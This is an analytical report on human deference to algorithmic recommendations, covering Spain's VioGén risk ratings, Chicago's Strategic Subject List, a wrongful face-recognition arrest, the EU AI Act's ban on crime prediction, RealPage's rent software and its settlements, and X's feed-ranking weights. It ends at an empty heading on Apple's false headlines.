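Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, reported that officers keep the risk level the system computes in 95% of cases. Eticas concluded that an algorithm was in effect making the decision. The figure may be older than the audit, since AlgorithmWatch attributes it to a 2014 study. Eticas founder Gemma Galdon gave a range of 95 to 98% in an interview with ABC News.

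This agreement rate doesn't measure influence, and the one-way rule makes it especially hard to interpret. An officer who thinks a level is too high can't lower it, so her case counts as agreement. The other 5% should all be cases in which someone raised the level.

Officers also influence the rating because they answer the questions it is based on. Whether a man has shown controlling behaviour, for example, is partly a matter of opinion. A worried officer could answer "yes" to several questions where the answer is unclear and get a high rating without having to override it.

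The ministry could measure VioGén's influence by asking officers in a random sample of cases to record their own risk rating before they see the computed one. This would not delay anyone's protection. If the two ratings usually matched, the 95% acceptance rate would be much less worrying. If officers often rated the risk to women higher and then accepted the lower computed level, the rate would be evidence of automation bias in decisions that can be fatal.

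### Women killed after a low rating

Lobna Hemid went to the police in Madrid in 2022 after her husband beat her so badly that neighbours heard her screams. She told them that he regularly punched and kicked her. According to The Star, VioGén rated her risk as low and the officers accepted the rating. They let her go home, and her husband later killed her.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review covered 98 women who were killed after VioGén had assessed them, and that VioGén had rated the risk to 55 of them as negligible or low.

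Such figures don't by themselves show that VioGén ranks women badly. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, in *Policía predictiva*, point out that most women in the system have low ratings, and that killings are proportionally more common at the higher levels. Suppose that 50,000 women have a low rating and 25 of them are killed, while 1,000 have a high rating and 5 are killed. Low-rated women make up 25 of the 30 deaths, but high-rated women are ten times as likely to be killed. A system can therefore rank women's risk roughly correctly even when most deaths occur among those who get the least protection.

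Police protection also distorts tests of how accurate the ratings are. If police guard a woman rated high-risk and nobody attacks her, the rating looks like a false alarm, even if the protection prevented an attack. The difference in danger between women rated high and low could therefore be larger than the difference in recorded attacks. This resembles the selective labels problem in bail research.

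Evidence in VioGén's favour comes largely from people close to it. Martinez and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found it reduced repeat violence, but the study's lead author, López Ossorio, was one of those insiders. Insiders can do sound research and have data that others lack, but someone else needs to check their results. From 2018 onwards, Eticas offered the government a free, confidential audit. When nothing came of the offer, it worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a support organisation for survivors, to try to reconstruct the system from outside. Eighty per cent of the women it interviewed reported problems with VioGén. The interviews are good evidence of how these women experienced the system, but they can't establish how often its ratings are wrong.

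The killings therefore leave the formula's accuracy uncertain, but they raise a more direct question about whether the override works. Officers can raise a rating so that they can identify women like Hemid, whose answers produce a low risk level despite an alarming account. If officers almost never do so, the override will rarely correct these underestimates.

### What changed in 2025

Spain began using a new version of the software, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and its protocol took effect in mid-2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The main change to the ratings was to remove the lowest of the five levels, *no apreciado*, which meant that the assessment had detected no particular risk. The interior ministry acknowledged that this name appeared to conflict with the serious attacks that sometimes followed.

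Women in that category now count as low risk. According to Spain's Ministry of Equality, the old rules gave them a review every three months, protective measures if necessary, and the same help as anyone else reporting a crime. Police now review a low-risk woman without a court order within 90 days, which is no more often than before. The new name could still help if it makes her or the officer more cautious.

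After the rating, certain complex cases now go through a period of supervision before police can close them. Officers must also tell each woman her level and the main reasons for it, in a way that leaves a record. Eticas had found that only 35% of women knew their score. A woman who knows that her level is low, and why, can at least tell the officer what is missing from the form.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

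Spain's ministry sets detailed duties for each VioGén level, but the Chicago Police Department set almost none for its list when it began a trial in 2013 with a model from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Predictions put into practice* (2016), by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, is the main independent evaluation of the trial.

The first version of the model counted a person's links to homicide victims through shared arrests. He had a first-degree link if police had arrested him with someone who was later killed, and a second-degree link if they had arrested him with someone who had been arrested with a later victim. The model added up the links from the past five years, gave more weight to recent ones, and estimated how much more likely he was to be killed than the general public.

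The estimated risk grew faster with each additional link. For people with many links, the model produced risks thousands of times the normal level. Saunders and colleagues thought these estimates might reflect the shape of the fitted curve more than real danger. The designers capped the score at "500+".

Each police district was supposed to receive the names of the 20 highest-scoring people in its area, plus anyone who scored 500 or more. Headquarters staff then adjusted the selection using their own intelligence information, so some people on the list had lower scores than others who were left off. The list sent out on 26 March 2013 had 426 names.

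The department told commanders to act on the list but gave them no specific instructions. The researchers conducted 43 interviews across all 22 districts to find out what the commanders did. In seven districts, officers had orders to visit the people listed, usually at home. In ten, officers were to make contact with listed people if they noticed them. The other five combined the two approaches. Only one district had its commander or her representative deliver letters warning people of their risk, accompanied by someone from a charity that coordinated services for former offenders.

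Senior officers showed little interest in the list. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for crime in their areas, and more than two-thirds didn't mention the list. The researchers came to doubt that the programme counted as a prevention strategy.

### More arrests, but no fewer victims

The department would not let the researchers choose at random who went on the list. But headquarters had adjusted the list in a way that left off many people with high scores, and the researchers used this to build a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim and gave the most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrest record, police contact and risk score. The weighted group was equivalent to about 273 people. The listed people still had a higher average score, 269 against 209, so the researchers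 also adjusted for that difference.

People on the list were no less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. In a passage quoted by Statewatch (2016), the researchers report that this difference remained after they accounted for increased contact with the police. After the list appeared, citywide homicides fell by about four a month, but the researchers found similar drops when they tested false starting dates, so the decline had begun earlier.

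Saunders and colleagues suggest that some detectives may have used the list to find suspects after shootings. That would be a change of purpose, because the model estimated people's risk of being killed rather than of killing someone. Another possible explanation is that headquarters staff, who had intelligence that the researchers lacked, listed people they already suspected of violence. The comparison group can't fully account for such selection.

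Even if officers had used the list as intended, they could have reached only some of the people in danger. Just 16% of the 405 people killed in the following year had a link to an earlier victim, so a model built on those links gave no information about most of the others. According to the evaluation, a person at very high risk of homicide may have only a 1% chance of being killed within a year. At that rate, police would have to give effective help to a hundred such people to prevent one death.

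Fortune (2016) reports that John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, blamed the poor results mainly on how the police carried out the programme. According to MeriTalk, the department responded that it had extensively refined the system since RAND studied its earliest model. Both points are fair, and a better model with a real programme of help might still succeed. But the trial shows that a prediction is of little use to the person it concerns if nobody has decided what to do with it.

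ABC7 Chicago later reported that about 1,400 people were at the top of the list, and that 84% of those charged in one police operation were on it. If officers used the list to choose whom to investigate, that percentage isn't evidence of accuracy, because most of the people they charged would be on the list even if it predicted violence poorly. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

Dutch police gave up a tool that scored people's risk of future violence because they doubted its usefulness and weren't sure whether officers still used it, according to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023).

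### Face recognition matches as leads

Police forces often label a face recognition match an investigative lead only, so officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone. The case of Robert Williams, which Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2020, shows how weak that safeguard can be. Software matched a still from a Detroit shop's security video with his driving licence photograph, and the report carried a warning that the match was not grounds for arrest. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft. She picked out Williams, and police arrested him outside his home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours for a crime he had not committed. The line-up was not independent evidence, because the software had selected a man who resembled the thief, and anyone comparing the six photographs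 with the same video was likely to select him too. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to make arrests based on a match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

### What the EU's AI Act forbids

The European Union's AI Act limits how far police can rely on predictions about individuals. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits the sale or use of an AI system to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

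The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers only some kinds of crime prediction. Predictions about places generally fall outside it, unless a system uses the crime rate of someone's neighbourhood to score that person. Systems that help an officer assess whether someone is involved in a crime are also exempt, provided the officer's assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to that crime.

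Whether the ban applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely". In the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the word refers to what the prediction is based on, so a force cannot escape the ban just by having an officer approve every prediction. The word has a different meaning in data protection law, where it concerns whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision.

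Two examples adapted from the guidelines show the difference. In the first, software flags people as possible terrorists from their age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. An officer who reads the list and approves every name adds no fact about a crime, so her approval shouldn't make the system lawful. In the second, an officer already suspects two men of planning an armed robbery because she has found their conversations about buying weapons online. She may use software that combines crime locations with the movements of their cars to help her assess the risk.

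The officer's role is legally decisive because of what she knows before she consults the software, not her later approval of its output. The Commission accepts that other information could also take a prediction outside the ban, but only if it is "real, substantial and meaningful". It also points to a 2022 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on the automated screening of air passengers. The court required a person to review each positive match individually, using objective criteria, to judge whether the passenger might be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

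VioGén probably falls outside the ban, because it normally assesses a man after a report of a specific offence, which officers have to investigate. The ministry could also argue that a fixed formula with no machine learning is not an AI system. The Chicago list would have been harder to defend. The Commission thinks the ban probably covers, for example, a system that rates children as likely offenders because of their links to siblings or friends with high scores. Chicago's first model also judged people by their associates. It predicted victims, which the ban doesn't mention, but a police force that used such a list to look for future gunmen would be much closer to the prohibited practice.

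The guidelines also list as a permitted use a judge consulting a risk tool at a pre-trial detention hearing, because the judge is assessing someone already accused of a serious crime. Law enforcement tools that fall outside the ban because they support such an assessment are still high-risk under the Act and subject to other duties, including human oversight.

Breaking the ban can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but supervision is split among many authorities, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The guidelines are not binding. The ban may be hardest to enforce when an officer has a fact, but a weak one. A force could record a thin suspicion, run the software, and then treat a high score as confirmation. To detect this, a supervisor would need to know what the officer wrote down before seeing the score.

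## Rents: price recommendations that landlords can accept automatically

RealPage, a company in Richardson, Texas, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. A property manager may depart from the recommendation, just as a Spanish police officer may depart from a VioGén rating, but competing landlords may be using the same software. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, and in January 2025 they added six large landlords as defendants. The plaintiffs alleged that the landlords pooled confidential information and let one system align their rents, in breach of antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain competition.

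RealPage settled with the Department of Justice without admitting wrongdoing, so the department's claims against it never went to trial. The description of the software below is the government's account, taken from the amended complaint printed in the department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). It mostly concerns two programs, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM). A third, Lease Rent Options, relied mainly on competitor data that landlords entered by hand.

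### How the software allegedly arrived at a rent

Landlords using AIRM or YieldStar gave RealPage data that it updated every night, including the rents in signed leases after discounts, the length of each lease, and how many people had visited or applied. A renter can look up an advertised rent but not these figures. RealPage also used data from customers of its other products, which gave it data on more than 16 million homes, although AIRM and YieldStar priced only about 3 million.

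According to the complaint, the software calculated a rent each night for every floor plan, meaning a group of similar apartments in one building. It started with a list of comparable buildings, generally nearby ones with similar floor plans and similar rents over time. Landlords could review the list and ask RealPage to add or remove a building.

The software used the signed leases in those buildings to calculate a market range with a minimum and a maximum rent. It never recommended a rent below the minimum, but it could recommend one above the maximum.

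The software then forecast how many apartments would fall empty and how many people would apply. If leasing ran ahead of or behind the forecast, it recommended a new price. When a building had too little history, the software used records from a similar one. One of the country's largest landlords relied on such records at over 80% of its properties. The government argued that two rivals whose forecasts drew on the same records would get increasingly similar recommendations. Even when a building was leasing exactly as forecast, the software recommended raising the rent if competitors' rents had gone up, to keep the building's place in the market.

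The software calculated how far to move the rent by estimating how many leases the landlord would sign at each price. In an invented example, a landlord wants ten new tenants for its two-bedroom apartments this month. The software estimates that twelve would sign at the current rent of $2,000 and ten at $2,100. It recommends $2,100, a 5% increase, because the landlord should still get ten tenants at that rent.

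A property manager then reviewed the recommendation and entered a price for the floor plan. The software used that price to calculate a rent for each apartment, adjusting for features such as a good view, how long the apartment had been empty, and when the new lease would end.

### Why agreeing was easier than refusing

Every morning the manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one. She could accept the recommendations for all her floor plans at once, but she had to refuse them one at a time and give a written reason for each. RealPage instructed managers to cite something the model could not account for, such as building work nearby, rather than just a preference for another price.

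Leaving a price alone normally takes no effort. Here, keeping yesterday's rent counted as a refusal, so it needed a written reason too.

A property manager's reason for rejecting a recommendation went to a pricing adviser at RealPage or, at some landlords, to an in-house revenue manager certified by RealPage. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the regional manager, who was usually the property manager's boss. This happened especially when the property manager wanted to cut a rent that the software recommended raising. One customer complained that RealPage had almost "made it hard to do anything but" accept.

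Landlords who took the advisory service also agreed to judge the software by revenue growth rather than occupancy, and to adjust their leasing agents' commission to match. A manager who cut the rent to fill empty apartments would therefore look worse on the official measure, even if cutting it was the right decision.

RealPage asked managers for reasons only when they refused a recommended rent. A manager who accepted a steep rise against her own judgement didn't have to explain that to anyone, and the person reviewing refusals usually worked for RealPage, which sold the software. The firm that manages a building often doesn't own it, so an owner may reasonably want to know why a manager turned down a higher rent. One customer also said the checks stopped managers from acting on emotion.

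### Auto-accept

AIRM and YieldStar also had an auto-accept function, which put a recommendation into effect without the manager's approval if the change fell within set limits. RealPage preset the limits at 3% a day and 8% a week. Landlords could change them or switch the function off, so the preset alone doesn't show how many used it. But RealPage's internal guidance was for staff to confirm that auto-accept was "on" when setting up a new customer.

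Under ordinary auto-accept, the 5% rise in the invented building exceeds the daily limit and doesn't take effect automatically. With an option called partial auto-accept, the software applies as much of the rise as the limit allows:

$2,000 × 1.03 = $2,060.

If the software recommends $2,100 again the next morning, the remaining rise is 1.9%, within the daily limit, and the two rises together come to 5%, within the weekly limit. The full recommendation takes effect in two days without anyone looking at it, so the daily cap only delays the rise. Tenants in the middle of a lease keep their old rent, but people signing or renewing one are offered the new price.

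Auto-accept turns an advisory system into an executive one for every change inside the limits, and leaves the landlord over the loop.

According to the complaint, RealPage trained its advisers to widen those limits over time, until customers trusted the software enough to accept every recommendation. If a landlord didn't want auto-accept, advisers were to persuade it to turn the function on with limits of 0%, so that it would accept no changes. Once the function was on, advisers only had to ask the landlord to raise the limits, rather than to decide whether to delegate its pricing.

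### How often landlords followed the recommendation

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price for the floor plan was within 1% of it. By that definition, landlords nationwide accepted 40–50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023, which suggests that they often used their own judgment. The government used wider definitions, by which landlords appeared to follow the recommendations much more often.

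| Final price within | Range around a $2,000 recommendation | Share of final prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,980–$2,020 | 40–50% |
| 2.5% | $1,950–$2,050 | Nearly 60% |
| 5% | $1,900–$2,100 | More than 85% |

The wider ranges include managers who moved their prices part of the way towards the recommendation. A RealPage employee said the gap between the recommended and final prices was a more useful measure than a count of acceptances.

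As with bail scores, though, a decision that matches the recommendation wasn't necessarily influenced by it. If the rent was $2,000 yesterday, the software recommends $2,040 and the manager leaves it at $2,000, she has refused the recommendation but her price is within 2.5% of it. Rents rarely jump by more than a few per cent overnight, so the 5% range must include many prices that would have been the same without the software.

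None of the three percentages measures the software's influence, and RealPage's narrow definition can understate it. A manager who was planning to cut the rent to $1,900 might see a recommendation of $2,100 and settle on $2,000. RealPage would record a refusal, although its software had raised the rent by $100.

### Influence after an override

The government also alleged that a landlord could refuse every recommendation and still charge rents that depended on its competitors' confidential data. This was possible because the manager's override applied to the price of the floor plan, and the software made adjustments afterwards.

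One of these adjustments depended on when a lease would end. If too many leases end in the same month, the landlord has to fill many apartments at once and may need to lower the rent. The software therefore set higher rents for leases that would end in a crowded month, to nudge renters towards a slightly shorter or longer term, but it did not offer discounts for leases ending in quiet months. A setting called market seasonality, which RealPage strongly recommended, also factored in when competitors' leases would end.

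In the invented building, the manager rejects the $2,100 and enters $2,000. RealPage's data show that many apartments in nearby buildings will come free in twelve months, so the software adds, say, $30 to the price of an ordinary twelve-month lease, and renters are offered $2,030.

As the complaint describes it, the allegation is strongest for landlords who had market seasonality switched on. It also doesn't establish how large the adjustments were, and they may have mattered much less than the floor plan price. But an acceptance rate calculated from floor plan prices excludes the adjustments.

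### Many landlords with one adviser

The rent in one landlord's new lease becomes data for its neighbours' recommendations, whereas a bail recommendation for one defendant doesn't usually change the recommendation for the next. If one landlord accepts a rise, the market range moves up, and the software may then recommend higher rents to the others. Landlords who have never bought the software may also raise rents as the market rises. A study that measured RealPage's influence on one manager at a time would miss these effects.

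RealPage told customers that "a rising tide raises all ships". One of its vice presidents said landlords gained more from everybody succeeding than from competing in a way that kept the industry down. The government used such remarks to argue that landlords knew the software would align their prices. The alleged wrong was sharing data and agreeing to use a common system. This is different from a pricing program learning on its own to keep prices high, or basing a price on a shopper's personal data.

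The complaint alleges that landlords also coordinated in older ways, with managers phoning and emailing competitors about rents and sharing figures in online documents. If true, these allegations make the landlords look worse, but they make it harder to tell how much of any excess rent the software caused.

### Estimates of the effect on rents

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 in a working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024). They found that buildings using pricing software raised rents faster than others when demand was strong and cut them faster when it was weak, which is what good advice should produce. They also found higher rents where more of the market used the software. A model in which the software's users coordinated their rents fitted the data better than one in which they set rents independently,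 and they estimated the cost of that coordination at about $25 a month per apartment.

In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a larger cost, averaging $70 a month for renters in apartments priced with the software, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The council drew on Calder-Wang and Kim's method, so its figure doesn't independently confirm theirs. Both estimates depend on a model of what landlords would have charged if they had set rents separately, which nobody observed.

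RealPage denies that its software raised rents unlawfully. It has pointed out that landlords can reject its recommendations and that these include cuts as well as increases. When it settled in November 2025, its lawyer said the company's past use of anonymised private data had led to lower rents and fewer empty apartments.

The finding about weak demand gives RealPage some support but doesn't settle the dispute, because software can cut rents promptly in a slump and still keep them higher, on average, than they would be if landlords competed without it. The comparison between markets where many landlords used the software and markets where few did is stronger evidence. It isn't conclusive either, because landlords may have been more likely to buy the software where they expected rents to rise.

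### What RealPage agreed to

The Department of Justice and RealPage filed their settlement on 24 November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina had approved it by 19 May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). In July, a court filing by the Department of Justice (2026) described the RealPage judgment as "entered". North Carolina was continuing its own case despite the settlement, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

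The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different terms for calculating rents each day and for training the models behind that calculation. For the daily calculation, RealPage generally may not use confidential data from properties with other owners. However, if a building has less than two years of its own records and no comparable records from its owner are available, RealPage may use records from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. RealPage can also make limited use of surveys it carried out before the end of September 2024.

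RealPage may still train its models on other landlords' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease. The Department of Justice reasons in its explanation of the deal, the *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), that data this old should raise few concerns about competition because most leases last a year. The existing models are not allowed to distinguish between areas smaller than a state.

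The settlement allows auto-accept, but each landlord must set its own limits because RealPage can no longer supply them. RealPage also may not impede or discourage refusals, and it may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or its own staff for persuading them to accept. Landlords may still keep records of why they refused. If the software limits how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's, the limit must be the same for increases and decreases. Landlords must also be able to let recommendations fall as far below the market range as they can rise above it.

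These terms make it easier for a manager to refuse, but they don't require her to look at anything. A landlord that chooses limits of 3% and 8% can run its pricing as it did under the preset, though having made the choice itself, it will find it harder to blame the vendor's default. A court-appointed monitor is to oversee RealPage's compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months.

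### Whether the settlement goes far enough

In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), David Fisher of the American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that promotes competition, questioned whether the terms would work.

Fisher found the ban on using competitors' data in the daily calculation ambiguous. It could protect every property with a different owner from the building being priced, or only properties that don't use RealPage's pricing software. The second reading would let RealPage go on using its customers' data to advise their rivals. Fisher thought that other parts of the text favoured the first reading, but that RealPage had an incentive to adopt the second. The department's explanation of November 2025 also supports the first reading, because it describes the clause as ensuring that recommendations rest solely on an owner's own confidential data and on public information.

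The settlement also treats information that landlords enter about their competitors as a separate category. Fisher worried that a landlord could gather its rivals' plans and enter them into the software, especially where a few firms dominate a local market. He wrote that RealPage could also use such entries in training, but the proposed judgment forbids that, as well as passing one owner's entries on to another. What a landlord has learned about its rivals could still affect the software's advice to that landlord. This is hard to reconcile with the department's statement that the advice would rest solely on the owner's own data and public information.

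His most interesting objection would apply even if RealPage used no confidential data. If the company recommended a 20% rise to all its customers in a city, each would expect the others to have received similar advice and would feel safe raising its rents by 10%. RealPage's acceptance rate would be zero, but rents across the city would rise by 10%. A landlord that held its rents down could win tenants from the rest, so the scheme might collapse. It would be more likely to last where there are few landlords and they expect each other to follow the advice.

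The limits on training data may not prevent this. Fisher pointed out that RealPage can combine old private data with recent public figures for the local area, such as those from the property website Zillow.

The Department of Justice stood by the settlement in *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2026), its reply to eight public comments. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the department told the court the deal fully resolved the problem of landlords using the software to inflate rents. In its November explanation, the department had relied on the limits on data, the ban on competing buildings sharing borrowed records, and the changes to auto-accept and overrides.

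Those measures directly address data sharing. They are less convincing against Fisher's 20% example, where each landlord can refuse the recommendations and does. He asked the department to keep tracking rents in the affected markets and to reopen the case if rents stayed above the competitive level. Rent levels would be a better test of the settlement than a fall in the acceptance rate.

### Settlements with landlords and renters

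Several of the landlords that the Department of Justice sued settled separately. Its list of filings in the case, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, shows proposed settlements with Cortland in January 2025, Greystar in August and LivCor in December. The US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina issued its *Final Judgment* (2026) on Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental homes, on 2 March. Courthouse News reported that Greystar had also agreed to pay nine states $7 million.

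LivCor agreed to pay the same amount to nine states, and a judge approved the settlement in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). In the Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), the company denied any fault or wrongdoing.

Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes, settled with the Department of Justice in July 2026. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on the deal, Willow Bridge cannot use pricing software trained on other landlords' confidential data, pool data from the different owners whose buildings it manages, or agree with a competing manager to use a particular pricing program. The first restriction is stricter than RealPage's terms, which still allow RealPage to train its models on other landlords' old leases. Willow Bridge would therefore apparently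 have to avoid a product that RealPage is allowed to sell.

Renters brought their own cases in late 2022 and early 2023 against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements. The filing is dated 15 October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). That is less than a tenth of what the White House economists estimated the software cost renters in 2023 alone, although a settlement reflects the risk of losing at trial as well as the size of the harm. Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case* reports further settlements in September between the District of Columbia and two landlords.

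### State laws on shared pricing tools

The settlements bind only the companies that signed them, but some states have passed laws that apply more widely. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The definition isn't limited to confidential data.

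California makes it illegal to use or distribute such a tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting the price it recommends, but doesn't ban the tools outright. The law also makes it easier to sue over an alleged agreement, because plaintiffs don't have to rule out at the outset that the firms acted independently. It doesn't define coercion, so a court might have to decide whether written reasons and a call to the manager's boss amount to coercion or only to persistent selling.

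Connecticut's rule, also in force since January 2026, applies only to housing. It forbids landlords to set rents or occupancy levels with software that analyses competitors' nonpublic data. The ban applies even if a manager considers each recommendation carefully and is free to reject it, because it depends on the data the software uses.

New York passed a broader law against rent-setting algorithms in October 2025. RealPage sued the following month, arguing that its recommendations are constitutionally protected speech. That argument has some force when a manager reads a recommendation and decides for herself, but much less when auto-accept changes the rent before anyone has read the recommendation.

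## News: ranked feeds and machine-written alerts

Someone reading a social media feed sees the posts that the software picked but not the ones it left out, so she can't compare its choices with the alternatives. A property manager, by contrast, can compare the rent that software recommends with the one she had in mind. About a quarter of American adults rely mainly on social media for news, according to Pew Research Center figures cited in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

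Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed, with the newest at the top. Most large platforms now order posts by predicting what each user will react to. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its default "For You" feed, so that feed is the easiest to describe.

### How X ranks a feed

When someone opens X, the software first collects candidate posts for the feed. The 2025 version of the code gathered about 1,700, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Some came from accounts the user followed, and the software chose the rest from other accounts, using models of the user's interests and past behaviour.

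A machine-learning model then predicts how this particular user would react to each candidate. It estimates the chance that she will like the post, reply to it, repost it or look at it for a long time, and the chance that she will block the author or report the post. The software multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

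X released its working weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (the title means "copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), lists them:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reply, quotation or sending by private message | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
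| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The software adjusts the scores before it ranks the posts. It multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, and it lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author so that one account can't fill the feed.

Before ranking, filters remove duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old and posts from accounts the user has blocked. Another filter uses safety labels, such as one for suspected spam. Some labels keep a post out of strangers' feeds but leave it visible to the author's followers. The author still gets reactions from regular readers and may not know why new readers have stopped arriving.

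### How one weight can reverse the order of two posts

Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5, according to a developer's analysis, *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. By August 2026 the weight of a reply had fallen to 5, while that of a like was still 0.5.

In an invented example, a user might see a reporter's post about a hospital reopening its emergency department, or a politician's taunt aimed at a rival. The model predicts that she is more likely to like the hospital story and more likely to reply to the taunt. Ignoring all other reactions, the scores are:

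| | Hospital story | Taunt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 2% |
| Score if a reply counts 5 | 0.10 + 0.05 = **0.150** | 0.02 + 0.10 = **0.120** |
| Score if a reply counts 13.5 | 0.10 + 0.135 = **0.235** | 0.02 + 0.27 = **0.290** |

Changing the reply weight from its 2023 value to its 2026 value moves the hospital story above the taunt. The two posts tie when a reply counts 8. The user's tastes are the same in both cases, and nobody has judged whether either post is true or important. Whoever chose the weight decided what kind of post should rank first, much as a lender does when it sets a threshold, and applied that decision to every user.

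If the user follows the politician but not the reporter, the hospital story ranks lower even with the 2026 weight, because its score is about 0.113 (0.150 × 0.75).

X's feed may not have become less quarrelsome since 2023, because the company has also replaced the prediction model and changed other weights. A post's reach also isn't proportional to its score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* makes this point about the 2023 code, which multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four. Their reach might have less than doubled or more than quadrupled, depending on the user and the post.

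*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted chances of likes and reports, not actual likes and reports. Some people missed this, divided the report weight of −234 by the like weight of 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code to clear this up. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so the predicted chance of a report would hardly affect the score without a very large weight. If the invented user had a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting the taunt, the taunt's score would fall by only about 0.023.

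### What X's latest release changed

X's earlier releases contained mostly a demonstration version of the model, according to Antipov. On 13 August 2026 X added the working weights, filtering code, systems for scoring spam and abuse, and the code it uses to train and run the model. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders can run parts of the ranking system themselves, in a TechCrunch interview quoted by Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

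X also began testing a page called Under the Hood, where some users can download a summary of any labels that may have limited the visibility of their account or posts in the past month. The summary makes hidden restrictions easier to contest.

X did not publish the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X argued publishing them would help people evade the rules. That is a reasonable worry about spammers, but withholding these systems leaves outsiders unable to check the part of the system most likely to produce complaints of censorship.

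Bekavac and Mayer studied the code X released in 2025, tracing each decision back from the finished feed to whatever produced it. In 13 places, they reached a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The components that filtered and ranked posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August release has since supplied important missing pieces, including the weights, but outsiders still cannot confirm that published code is the code a company runs.

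The feed also keeps changing. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, and another meant to identify posts people read to the end. X hasn't disclosed how much weight these predictions get relative to likes and replies (Tom's Guide, *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*). Rewarding reading time might promote false but suspenseful stories as well as careful explanations.

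### What is left to the editor and the reader

A ranked feed takes over the front-page editor's job of selecting what to show, but readers still choose among the posts it shows them. Many people keep the default feed, though. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited X users in 2023, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, X's default, although a chronological feed was available in the next tab.

Some platforms now let readers state their preferences directly. Facebook users can describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of, according to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026). The ranking system combines these requests with what it infers from users' behaviour. If someone asks for less politics but lingers over political arguments, the two signals conflict, and Meta determines how the system weighs them.

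Editors at the Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet rate each story's news value and indicate how long it should stay prominent, and an algorithm uses those ratings to order the home page. The software saves them from moving headlines around all day, but a journalist has read each story and judged its importance before the software places it. X's nearest equivalent to a news value is a prediction that people will react to a post.

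The Swedish method wouldn't work for a platform where strangers publish millions of posts a day, since no newsroom could read them all. It also lets editors promote a worthy story that nobody wants, or overlook one that matters to readers unlike themselves. But readers who dislike the editors' choices at least know whom to complain to.

### Apple's false headlines

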